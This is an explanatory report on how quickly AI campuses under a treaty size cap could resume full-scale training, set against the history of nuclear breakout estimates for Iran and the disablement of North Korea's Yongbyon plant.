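# How fast could an AI campus held under a size cap return to full-scale training? Breakout times for grandfathered, partitioned and downsized sites

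## What is the problem with AI campuses that already exceed a size cap?

An AI campus is a site of data center buildings with shared power and networking, where companies train and run AI models. The largest draw about a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Governments that wanted to slow AI development by treaty might agree on a facility cap, a limit on the computing capacity or power of any single site. Some existing campuses would already exceed the cap when it took effect. The treaty's drafters would have to decide whether to exempt these sites, require their owners to split them into smaller parts, or require them to remove chips until the sites fit under the cap. An owner could later undo any of these arrangements, some much faster than others, and a fast reversal would leave other countries little time to react.

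### Chips, fabric and training runs

An AI campus houses accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Analysts usually measure a site's capacity in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100 GPU, because newer accelerators do the work of several H100s. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the price of an H100 at $40,000.

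Technicians mount the accelerators in servers, often eight to a server, and stack the servers in racks. One Nvidia design packs 72 accelerators into a single rack. Cables and switches join the racks into a fabric, the high-speed network that lets many accelerators work on one training run. Almost all the electricity a rack uses becomes heat, so the halls also need pumps and chillers, and the densest racks need liquid piped to the chips. The power each accelerator needs depends on the hardware, but 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the networking and cooling, is a reasonable assumption for chips of the past few years. At that rate, a gigawatt can power between 500,000 and about 670,000 accelerators.

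A training run is the computation that makes a model. The model consists of parameters, hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and the run adjusts them again and again until the model does better on its training data. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. The time it takes is a matter of division:

run time = total FLOP ÷ (number of accelerators × FLOP per second of each × utilization)

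*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calculates that 16 H100s, running at 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilization (half their theoretical speed), need 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times the larger amount to train its V3 model. By the same formula, 100,000 H100s would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in just under three hours. That time is optimistic because real clusters of that size lose some efficiency, but even a time several times longer explains why treaty drafters worry about big sites.

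The formula assumes that all the accelerators can work on the same run, which requires a fast network, or fabric, between them. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 25 H100s before training begins, and training needs several times more memory for intermediate results. Engineers therefore spread one model over many accelerators, which pass partial results to each other throughout the calculation. They also run many copies of the model on different data. After every step, the copies pool their corrections so that all of them start the next step with the same parameters. A run takes many thousands of steps, and on a slow network the accelerators spend much of their time waiting. Astral Codex Ten argues that hundreds of small consumer chips are a poor substitute for one H100 for similar reasons, since delays and memory limits make each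 chip far less useful than its raw speed would suggest.

Inference, which means answering users' requests with a finished model, is less demanding than training because a modest group of accelerators can hold the model and serve requests without exchanging data with other groups. A partitioned campus could therefore keep earning money from inference even if it could not train a large model across the whole site.

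### The cap and three ways to meet it

Drafters could write a cap in megawatts or in H100-equivalents. Power is easier to check from outside the site, but each new generation of accelerators does more work per watt, so a fixed megawatt limit allows more computing over time. A limit in H100-equivalents avoids this problem, but someone has to go inside and count chips. Either cap restricts how fast a site can compute, but doesn't directly restrict how large a model the owner can eventually train there. With a tenth of the capacity, a 60-day training run would take 600 days. Few developers would wait that long, and inspectors would have many more chances to find the run.

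The mildest option for an existing campus is grandfathering, which exempts sites that predate the cap. The exemption might be unconditional, but more plausibly the owner would have to accept inspectors, run only inference, or keep part of the site switched off. The accelerators, network fabric and power supply all stay in place, and compliance depends on how the owner uses them.

Partition means splitting the campus into parts, each under the cap, that cannot jointly run one training job. The accelerators all stay on site, but the owner cuts or throttles the network fabric between the parts. How quickly the campus could return to full-scale training depends largely on what separates them, which could be a switch setting that an engineer can change from a keyboard, missing cable, or separate buildings under separate owners.

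An owner who chooses downsizing removes accelerators until the campus is under the cap, then stores them, disperses them to other sites or destroys them. Stored accelerators can be trucked back. To replace destroyed ones, the owner must find a seller willing to supply new chips. In all three cases, the halls, cooling plant and grid connection remain, still sized for the original load.

Suppose two rival governments each own a campus ten times the size of the cap. One destroys nine-tenths of its accelerators, and the other unplugs the cables between ten sections of its site. Both comply on the day of the inspection, and no section of the second campus can train anything larger than the whole of the first can. If both governments then change their minds, the second regains its full campus as soon as technicians reconnect the cables, while the first has to find hundreds of thousands of chips.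 The first government can foresee this before it signs, so it will either refuse to destroy anything or insist that its rival do the same. A party that makes its compliance slow to reverse therefore gives the other side valuable time, and once it has complied, it has the most to lose if its rival's compliance is quick to reverse.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is the time between deciding to violate an agreement and having the prohibited product. In nuclear diplomacy, the product is enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, and negotiators used breakout time to compare limits on Iran's enrichment programme. Under a cap on AI facilities, the product is a finished model.

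Breakout time includes both restoration time and run time. Restoration time runs from the decision to violate the cap until the campus can again train at full scale. Run time is how long the computation then takes. If an owner needed a week to reconnect a site and 60 days for the run, the breakout time would be 67 days, assuming that no training began before the whole site was ready. A grandfathered campus may have almost no restoration time, but its owner still has to wait for the run to finish. Other parties care most about warning time, the part of the breakout time left once they have detected the violation. If they took 30 days to detect it, they would have 37 days to respond.

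Nobody appears to have published a breakout estimate for a grandfathered, partitioned or downsized campus. Any estimate has to combine measured components with assumptions about the rest.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No international cap on the size of AI facilities is in force, and the number of sites that a cap would have to deal with is growing quickly. New AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They also report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Most campuses above any plausible cap would therefore probably be American, and exempting them unconditionally would preserve the American lead, giving China an obvious reason to object.

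Two proposals describe in some detail where existing chips should be. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted the older one, an international agreement, in November 2025. It is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, until developers can build it safely. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of older models above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each party must bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared and monitored facility. It must also submit a register of those clusters, listing the location, type and number of the chips and the links between them, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice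 and approval. Broken chips count as working ones until officials have certified their destruction.

Scher and colleagues would let big data centers stay where they are, in private hands, so long as the parties can monitor them. For a large campus, this amounts to grandfathering with conditions. The coalition's technical body could also limit the bandwidth between chips, to tell permitted inference from prohibited training, and require owners to power down any hardware it cannot verify. The draft sets no ceiling on the size of a monitored site, and it could even make sites larger, since the technical body may order parties to gather their chips into fewer facilities, where inspectors can watch them more easily and other parties could disable them if necessary. A facility cap would have the real drawback of spreading the same chips over more sites.

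Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the chips in existence is a weakness. A country that broke the agreement might build superintelligence quickly, leaving others little time to stop it. If the parties instead decommissioned their chips and the supply chain behind them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive design so that existing models could still be used, and they are optimistic that strong verification, with the political will to enforce it, would be enough.

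The other proposal is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released on 9 July 2026. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, the two governments would first locate about 98.5 percent of AI chips, using customer records and the visibility of large data centers. They would then move these chips to licensed "whitesites" open to the other side's auditors, while auditors in the chip factories ensured that new chips went there too. Training would continue at these sites under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise together.

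The location of the whitesites also matters. Under the scheme described in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, and American chips would need encrypted "continue" messages from China. The wider arrangement would let each side destroy the other's compute. The "dry tinder" in the title refers to the worry that AI could advance explosively if the deal broke down. Forethought considers this a minor drawback for people who expect disaster anyway. It is a much bigger one for people who think a shortage of computing power would otherwise have kept progress gradual. Putting the data centers in Mongolia would also run against current American policy. Hale (2026), in *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*, reported in November that President Trump was looking to ban American firms from building AI data centers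 abroad.

Political support for any slowdown is thin. On the weekend of 12 September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced models. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that nearly 1,400 employees of such companies signed a statement asking for tools to "pace" automated AI development. Trump rejected the idea within days, saying that America must stay ahead of China, and the executive behind the proposal conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries may be out of reach (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). Beijing dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering", although Singer thinks this position could change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. On 29 September, Trump and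 technology executives agreed on voluntary safety standards, including independent audits. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he repeated his support for rapid data center construction on the same occasion. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll earlier that month, 55 percent of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development.

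Larsen and Dean, who helped write Plan A, have since suggested a smaller first step in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). They want companies to disclose how they use their computing power, let auditors check the figures, and shift some computing power from improving AI to other work, such as serving customers. In their example, a company devotes 64 percent of its compute to research that makes AI more capable and 19 percent to customers. They roughly estimate that capping the research share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration in which AI improves AI, by a year. Governments could use that year to put Plan A or the MIRI agreement in place. The hardware wouldn't change, so a company could return to its old allocation by reassigning jobs.

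Stricter limits depend on monitoring technology that Astral Codex Ten estimates is one to two years from being ready. If governments agreed to halt training now, they would probably have to switch data centers off and use inspectors and satellites to check compliance, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026). A campus that had been switched off would still have all its accelerators and cables in place.

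## How did nuclear negotiators calculate breakout time?

The diplomats who negotiated over Iran's nuclear programme from 2013 to 2015 also had to deal with a large existing plant. Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and had so far refused to dismantle any, Acton (2014) reported in *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?*. The countries negotiating with Iran (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) could ask for fewer working machines, a smaller stock of enriched uranium, a ban on better designs, or some mixture of these. American officials compared the mixtures by the breakout time each would leave Iran.

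### Enrichment and separative work

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of the element) that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. Power stations mostly use fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons need about 90 percent. To enrich uranium, technicians turn it into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into centrifuges, which spin so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 collects towards the wall. One centrifuge separates the isotopes only a little, so engineers connect a hundred or more in a cascade. The cascade produces enriched uranium and depleted waste, called tails. A former American nuclear official explains in Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* that the same equipment can make reactor fuel or weapons-grade uranium, depending on how its operators run it.

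Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). Let F, P and T be the masses of feed, product and tails, and f, p and t the fraction of uranium-235 in each. As much uranium must come out as went in, and the same holds for the uranium-235, which fixes the amount of feed:

F ÷ P = (p − t) ÷ (f − t)

The work is then

SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

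The function V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and grows as the mixture becomes purer in either isotope. The sum therefore measures how much more separated the isotopes are at the end than at the start. With natural uranium as feed and 0.3 percent uranium-235 left in the tails, producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent takes about 218 kilograms of feed and 193 SWU. Analysts usually allow about 25 kilograms for a first weapon, following the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. That requires roughly 4,800 SWU, which most published estimates round to 5,000.

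Most of this work comes early. In natural uranium, each kilogram of uranium-235 is mixed with about 140 kilograms of uranium-238. At 3.67 percent enrichment, only 26 kilograms of uranium-238 are left, and at 20 percent, 4. By the time uranium reaches 20 percent, the operators have done about 90 percent of the work needed for weapons-grade material, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). FPRI, an American foreign policy think tank, calls partly enriched uranium "stored enrichment work", a phrase it took from the Princeton researchers Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser.

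### The calculation

Breakout time is the work still to be done, divided by the work the centrifuges do in a year:

breakout time = (SWU for one weapon − SWU stored in enriched uranium) ÷ (number of centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year)

Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, did between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. Olli Heinonen, formerly the IAEA's head of inspections, calculated breakout times for several cases at the higher rate in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. He and Simon Henderson reported the American estimate for 5,060 machines in the institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*. Dividing the SWU required by the centrifuges' total SWU per year comes close to the published figures whenever Iran starts from natural uranium.

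| Centrifuges and feed | Work needed (SWU) | Work per year (SWU) | Division gives | Published estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9,000 IR-1s, natural uranium | 5,000 | 9,000 | 6.7 months | 6 to 7 months |
| 6,500 IR-1s, natural uranium | 5,000 | 6,500 | 9.2 months | about 9 months |
| 5,060 IR-1s, natural uranium | 5,000 | 5,060 | 11.9 months | about a year |
| 9,000 IR-1s, plenty of 3.5 percent uranium | about 1,000 | 9,000 | 1.3 months | 3 months |

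The division is less accurate in the last case. Part of the gap is probably the time operators would need to rearrange cascades built for reactor fuel. That time is a larger share of the total when the enrichment itself takes only weeks.

The 2015 deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), allowed Iran to enrich with 5,060 IR-1s and keep 300 kilograms of uranium at no more than 3.67 percent. *Coming Up Short*, an essay from 2026, supplies rounded figures for a simple two-step route to a bomb under these limits:

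1. To make 25 kilograms of 90 percent uranium, Iran needs about 1,000 kilograms of 3.67 percent uranium and 25 × 40 = 1,000 SWU.
2. To make those 1,000 kilograms from natural uranium, it needs 1,000 × 4.7 = 4,700 SWU, so the whole route takes 5,700.
3. The 300 kilograms it may keep already hold 300 × 4.7 = 1,410 SWU, which leaves 4,290.
4. At 1 SWU each, 5,060 machines do 5,060 SWU a year, and 4,290 ÷ 5,060 is 0.85 years, or just over 10 months.

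The route takes more than 5,000 SWU because it is wasteful. The tails from its last step still contain 1.5 percent uranium-235, twice as much as natural uranium. The 300-kilogram limit applied to uranium hexafluoride, which is only about two-thirds uranium by weight, so the stock held closer to 950 SWU and the estimate rises to 11 months. But Iran could have installed more machines while enriching, and with two new 170-machine cascades a month the essay's estimate falls to nine months. The essay then adds time for reconfiguring the plant, by its own account a rough allowance, and gets close to a year.

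### From two or three months to a year

In April 2015, the White House put Iran's breakout time at two to three months and announced that the deal would extend it to at least a year, for at least ten years. Iran's breakout time was so short because it already held about 10,000 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, which let it skip the first 4,700 SWU of the route above and do only the last 1,000.

Removing that stock would not have been enough. Heinonen estimated that with all 18,000 of its IR-1s running, Iran could have broken out from natural uranium in about three months. Cutting the number of machines would have worked without a stock limit, but only if the cut was severe. Albright (2014), in *Next Steps to Achieve a Comprehensive Deal*, told the US Senate that a one-year breakout time meant about 2,000 IR-1s if Iran could keep large stocks, or 4,000 to 5,000 if it could not. The former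 official writing in Defense One compares the variables to sliders, because negotiators could raise one if they lowered another.

Packages of limits with the same breakout time could still differ in how easily Iran could undo them. Albright, who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, wanted low centrifuge numbers above all. The permitted machines would keep making low-enriched uranium, so Iran could exceed a stock limit just by no longer shipping the surplus abroad. Another proposal, converting the uranium from gas to solid oxide, would have added several weeks at most to a breakout, because Iran could convert it back. FPRI pointed out that Iran could blame a growing stock on an industrial accident or a transport delay, but would find it hard to explain installing extra machines. Heinonen called this slow route "creep-out" and thought it had already begun. Under an interim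 agreement of November 2013, Iran was supposed to hold less than 7.5 tonnes of uranium gas enriched to 3.5 percent, yet none of the IAEA's later reports showed its stock below that level.

Iran could also partly reverse the cut in its centrifuges, because the deal let it store the surplus machines. Critics and supporters disagreed about how fast it could reinstall them.

### Why a year?

Heinonen treated the breakout time acceptable to the powers as detection time plus action time. If Iran broke the deal openly, he expected the IAEA to notice within two weeks at worst, and its board to need another week or two to take formal action, such as referring the case to the UN Security Council. If Iran tried to hide the breach, inspectors would depend on environmental samples, and laboratory results would take at least two months. A second set of samples and Iran's explanations would add at least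 another month. He thought the world might then have only three or four months to act, which he considered extremely short. With a one-year breakout time, the same delays would leave about nine months.

Deciding what to do would take up some of those nine months. Heinonen and Henderson expected that technical staff at the IAEA and in Washington would first have to agree that Iran had violated the deal. Political leaders would then have to accept the finding and persuade other governments. Albright argued that a short breakout time would leave military intervention as the only available response, while a longer one would allow time for diplomatic pressure.

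None of this yields exactly 12 months. Albright's institute thought six months would be adequate under certain conditions. American negotiators had instructions to get a year and keep it for a decade or more, partly because of domestic politics. FPRI quotes Gary Samore, President Obama's former coordinator for arms control, as saying the administration needed a one-year figure to sell the deal to Congress and American allies.

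FPRI also doubted that extra time would help much. It argued that the United States or Israel would need only a few weeks to bomb the enrichment plants, and that diplomats were unlikely to dissuade a government that had already begun rushing to build a bomb. Iran might be more reluctant to start if it expected to be bombed at once. This argument depends on air strikes being able to stop a breakout, which the experience of 2025 and 2026 has made look doubtful.

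### What the estimate left out

The American estimate covered the time Iran needed to produce the uranium for a weapon, but not the time to build the weapon itself. Albright defended this on the grounds that producing the uranium was the slowest step and the only one that outsiders could reliably discover and then stop. Work on explosives, electronics and metal components was notoriously hard to detect. The omission also made little difference in 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) reports that American intelligence agencies expected the other steps to take about a year, and that Iran could do them while it was enriching. A complete weapon would therefore also have taken about a year.

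When the enrichment time later fell to weeks, leaving out weapon-building became misleading, because it was now the longer task. The Arms Control Association cites leaked reports of an Israeli assessment from June 2020, which estimated six months for the uranium and two years for the bomb. People who mistake the first figure for the second will think they have less time than they do, and may call for military action too early.

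Critics also questioned the choice of one bomb as the threshold. A country with a single untested device can't test it without using it up, and would invite attack in the meantime. FPRI thought Iran would want material for at least two weapons, and perhaps more than three. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* defended the deal and was written by someone who had helped produce an earlier American factsheet. It conceded that a one-bomb breakout would be mad, but kept the measure because everyone in the debate was using it. If Iran did want several bombs, the one-bomb estimate was cautious, because it understated the time Iran would need.

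Other critics thought the calculation wasn't cautious enough. American officials assumed that an IR-1 did 0.9 to 1 SWU a year, while Iran used a figure of 0.66. But Heinonen and Henderson read a 2014 remark by the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation as implying about 1.3, which would reduce the breakout time under the deal to seven or eight months. The Brookings author replied that Iran had wanted to stockpile enriched uranium as fast as it could, so it had little reason to run its machines below capacity for years. Eight years of operating data supported a figure of about 1. According to a press report cited by the Arms Control Association, the United States also had its own IR-1s to test. The defenders seem to have had the better evidence on this point.

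### Secret sites

The most serious objection was that Iran might not use its declared plants at all. Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, noted that the IAEA had caught six countries violating their commitments: Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Romania and Syria. All six had worked in secret rather than openly diverting material that inspectors were watching. Iran had hidden its early enrichment work until 2002, then started a second secret plant inside a mountain near Qom, which it admitted to in 2009 when Western governments were about to expose it. Acton called this secret route "sneak-out". He wanted the United States to give way on centrifuge numbers, if necessary, in return for much more intrusive inspections, including the right to take environmental samples anywhere open to the public and to interview scientists without minders.

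Albright replied that exposure of the Qom plant had badly damaged Iran's standing, even with Russia, and that Iran would probably hesitate to build another secret plant. He expected Iran to expand its declared programme, which it could defend as civilian, and decide later how to use it. Limits on centrifuges and their manufacture would slow Iran down whether it used declared or secret plants, because a secret plant also needs a supply of machines and parts. He agreed with Acton that inspectors needed wider powers.

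Acton's history of past violations is good evidence that inspections deter cheating at declared sites, but it doesn't show that limits on those sites are unnecessary, because the limits and the inspections were in force together. Heinonen also described a mixed route, in which Iran would make low-enriched uranium at a known plant and take it to a secret one for the final step. Because most of the enrichment would happen at the known plant, the secret one could be small enough to hide. To guard against this, inspectors would need a complete count of Iran's uranium and centrifuges, wherever they were.

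American officials knew that their estimate didn't cover secret sites. The Congressional Research Service notes that the US government had considered covert plants the more likely route, so the one-year estimate did not fully measure what Iran could do. A statement by American energy officials, reproduced by the United States Institute of Peace, listed the covert route as one of four that the deal was meant to block. The deal addressed that route through inspection rights, for which nobody had an equivalent number. The breakout estimate got most of the public attention, although Acton has said he worries "a lot more" about sneak-out.

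### Better centrifuges

A limit on the number of centrifuges restricts enrichment less as the centrifuges improve. Iran's second-generation IR-2m does 3 to 5 SWU a year. Iran said its IR-8 would do 16 times as much as an IR-1, and Albright calculated that 1,125 IR-8s could replace 18,000 IR-1s. A plant that small would also be much easier to hide. Heinonen and Henderson therefore wanted the deal to cap Iran's total capacity at 5,000 SWU a year, however many centrifuges it had. The JCPOA instead restricted Iran to the IR-1 for enrichment and limited its research on newer types.

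Knowledge proved harder to reverse than equipment. After Iran had gained experience with advanced centrifuges from 2019 onwards, State Department officials said that a return to the JCPOA would no longer restore the full one-year breakout time. *Coming Up Short* estimates that breakout would take six or seven months even under a much stricter deal, under discussion in 2026, that would leave Iran with no installed centrifuges and no enriched uranium. In 2025, Iran was installing about six cascades a month, with machines that do roughly 6 SWU each. At that pace, each month adds about 6,000 SWU of yearly capacity, more than the whole plant that the JCPOA permitted. The estimate assumes that Iran has enough centrifuges on hand, which may not be true after two wars, but a negotiator would have to be very sure of a shortage before relying on it.

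### After the American withdrawal

President Trump withdrew the United States from the JCPOA in May 2018. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them in announced steps. By June 2020 it held 1,088 kilograms of uranium enriched to between 2 and 4.5 percent, and estimates of its breakout time ranged from three to six months. The Arms Control Association took this as a warning that breakout time measures what a country could do and is a poor guide to what it intends. Iran's breakout time had fallen by half or more, yet Iran seemed to be bargaining for sanctions relief and showed no sign of having decided to build a bomb.

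The estimate kept falling. In March 2022, a State Department official put it at as little as one week. JINSA's *Blocking the Breakout* (2024) records that Secretary of State Antony Blinken said "one or two weeks" in July 2024. By May 2025, the Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate was "probably less than one week".

Most of the fall in breakout time came from enrichment work Iran had already done. It had begun enriching to 60 percent, and by June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium at that level. Turning 60 percent uranium into 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium takes only about 55 SWU if the operators are willing to leave 20 percent uranium-235 in the tails. That is about 1 percent of the work needed when starting from natural uranium. Acton, quoted by the National Security Journal, estimates that fewer than 200 centrifuges could do it in 10 to 20 days. The number of centrifuges,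 which had dominated the 2015 negotiations, therefore hardly mattered.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025) concluded that the attacks had destroyed or disabled all of the nearly 22,000 installed centrifuges. For the first time in over 15 years, the institute gave no breakout estimate. The IAEA had lost track of Iran's uninstalled centrifuges and enriched uranium, so the institute would have had to guess how many of those centrifuges had survived and how much of the uranium Iran could still reach.

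Others offered numbers, but they were measuring different things. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* reports that the Pentagon spoke of "one to two years", while Israel's atomic energy commission said the strikes had set back Iran's ability to build weapons by many years. Unnamed officials told CNN that the centrifuges were largely intact. In August, Iran Watch (2025) published scenarios in which Iran used secret plants and salvaged uranium and machines. Because the declared plants were no longer operating, analysts had to estimate breakout through secret ones, which the JCPOA figure had excluded.

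American intelligence agencies seem to have switched to estimating how long Iran would need to build a complete weapon. According to Ynetnews' *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, they estimated before the June 2025 strikes that this would take three to six months, and afterwards that it would take nine months to a year. A second war began on 28 February 2026, but two months later the estimate had not changed, partly because the American attacks concentrated on conventional military targets. The two wars had therefore added about six months to the estimate, and Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent had probably survived in tunnels too deep to bomb.

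In *Iran Will Probably Still Get Nukes*, a June podcast interview (Bateman and Acton 2026), Acton also guessed that Iran would need less than a year, possibly much less, if nobody interfered. He thought the real time would be longer because Iran would have to move uranium, machines and people above ground, where American and Israeli forces could hit them, so it would probably proceed in small steps. Breakout estimates normally leave out this caution, because they describe the fastest route a country could take if it ignored the risk of attack.

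By then, outsiders had little data to put into the formula. In June 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security (2026) described a "near-total" loss of monitoring. At a Security Council meeting in October, the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, appealed to Iran for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In November, Iran refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites until the war ended permanently. Stephen, in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, found no verified evidence that Iran had used the gap in monitoring to work on a bomb, but the IAEA could not establish where the 60 percent uranium was or whether anyone had enriched it further.

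## What happened when past agreements left equipment stored or disabled?

The one-year breakout estimate for the 2015 Iran deal depended on about 13,000 surplus centrifuges staying out of use. Iran still owned these machines and kept them at its main enrichment site, so critics asked how quickly its technicians could reinstall them. The same question applies to North Korea, which disabled its plutonium plants in 2007 but stored most of the parts. It also applies to the United States and Russia, which hold in reserve nearly 3,000 long-range warheads that they could load back onto missiles and bombers.

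### Iran's surplus centrifuges

Iran's surplus centrifuges were about 12,000 IR-1s and 1,000 of the more powerful IR-2ms. *The Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw*, by Graham Allison and Gary Samore (Harvard's Belfer Center, July 2015), said the machines would go to a warehouse under round-the-clock IAEA surveillance and that Iran could use them as spares.

Allison and Samore were answering Alan Kuperman of the University of Texas, who had attacked the plan in the *New York Times*. Kuperman thought it "laughable" to assume that Iran would leave the machines in the warehouse while it raced for a bomb. He put the breakout time under the deal at about three months and explained in the Belfer Center's *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges* how he got there from 12:

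1. A bomb might need only 13 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium instead of 27, which halves the time to six months.
2. Iran could turn a sixth of its nearly 20 percent enriched uranium back into gas and start from that, which leaves four months.
3. It could reinstall the 1,000 IR-2ms over the first two months and nearly double its capacity, which leaves three.

The stored machines account for only one of the nine months because Kuperman counted them last. Extra capacity saves more time on a long job than on a short one, so if Iran still had 12 months of work ahead of it, the same 1,000 machines would cut the time to about seven months.

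Brookings agreed that Iran would use the stored machines, but argued that installing, balancing and starting thousands of them would take a long time. Centrifuges spin so fast that careless assembly destroys them. Iran had installed just over 5,000 in the year to November 2012 and 6,000 in the next, a pace at which 13,000 would take more than two years. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Kuperman, because Iran had to manufacture the earlier machines under sanctions, while the stored ones already existed. Allison and Samore thought that reassembly and repairs would take only "weeks or even months". Albright told the Senate that Iran could reinstall the IR-2ms and some IR-1s in several months, soon enough to bring the breakout time well below a year.

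Both sides expected inspectors to notice at once. Kuperman replied that this was irrelevant because he was describing an open dash for a bomb. He was right that monitoring a warehouse does not slow a breakout, but if other parties learn of the violation on the first day, almost all of the breakout time becomes warning time.

In July 2016, six months after the deal took effect, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Ali Akbar Salehi, said Iran could restore its old capacity within 45 days. Heinonen judged this plausible in the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Iran's Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks*. Iran had stored the piping, cooling systems and electronics intact along with the centrifuges, and its technicians had already installed more than 20,000 centrifuges. But they would have had to reinstall about 250 a day at Natanz alone, and in their best year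 they had averaged 16 a day. Salehi also had a reason to choose a low number, because he was making a threat.

Most of Iran's surplus IR-1 centrifuges were evidently still idle in February 2022, even though Iran had begun to exceed the JCPOA's limits in 2019. *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0* (Misztal and Ruhe, 2022) reports 5,766 IR-1s in operation by then, only a few hundred more than the deal had allowed for enrichment. But Iran was also running 1,024 IR-2ms, about as many as it had put into storage, and 832 machines of newer types. An IR-2m has about four times the enrichment capacity of an IR-1, so Iran had little reason to bring the old ones back.

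Storage at least meant that Iran had to reinstall the machines before using them. The interim agreement of November 2013 had only required Iran to leave its idle centrifuges switched off. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iranian Centrifuge Advances* estimated that Iran could break out in two months with the centrifuges it was running at the time, or in one month if it switched on all the centrifuges it had installed.

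### Concrete at Arak

The 2015 deal was stricter about the unfinished reactor at Arak, which Brookings expected to produce enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year. Iran removed the calandria, the core vessel that holds the fuel channels, and filled its openings with concrete. The IAEA confirmed this in January 2016. Iran kept the ruined vessel, and the other parties agreed to help it rebuild the reactor to a design that would make much less plutonium.

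Three years later, Salehi said on Iranian television that Iran had secretly bought a duplicate set of tubes for the calandria. He said he had not told the negotiators about them because they would have wanted those filled with concrete too. If this was true, Iran had made it easier to rebuild the part it had destroyed. But Iran never started the reactor, and was still rebuilding it when Israel bombed the site in June 2025. Of the Iranian cases, Arak is the one where disablement lasted, although Iran may have preferred the uranium route by then.

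### Yongbyon

North Korea made its plutonium at Yongbyon, a complex with a plant that made fuel rods, a small reactor that irradiated them, and a reprocessing plant that extracted plutonium from the spent rods. In July 2007, North Korea shut all three under a deal with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea that promised it fuel oil and relief from sanctions. IAEA inspectors sealed the buildings. Siegfried Hecker, a Stanford physicist who visited repeatedly, called the shutdown "readily reversible" in August 2007 slides held by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

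The negotiators wanted something that would take longer to undo, which they called disablement. According to the Arms Control Association's *NK Shuts Down Reactor; Talks Progress*, the options included drilling holes in key parts of the plants or filling them with concrete. North Korea mostly agreed to milder steps. Its workers began in November 2007 while an American team watched, and Hecker inspected the results the following February. His report appears in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *North Korea and Its Nuclear Program* (2008).

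| Plant | Main disablement steps | Estimated time to undo them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fuel fabrication | Remove and store three dissolver tanks, nine furnaces and eight lathes | Close to a year to prepare a new load of fuel |
| Reactor | Cut cooling pipes, strip the inside of the cooling tower, unload 8,000 fuel rods, remove the control rod drives | A year for the tower, according to its chief engineer; much less, according to Hecker |
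| Reprocessing | Cut two of four steam lines, remove the drives of the machines that move and cut spent fuel | A matter of months |

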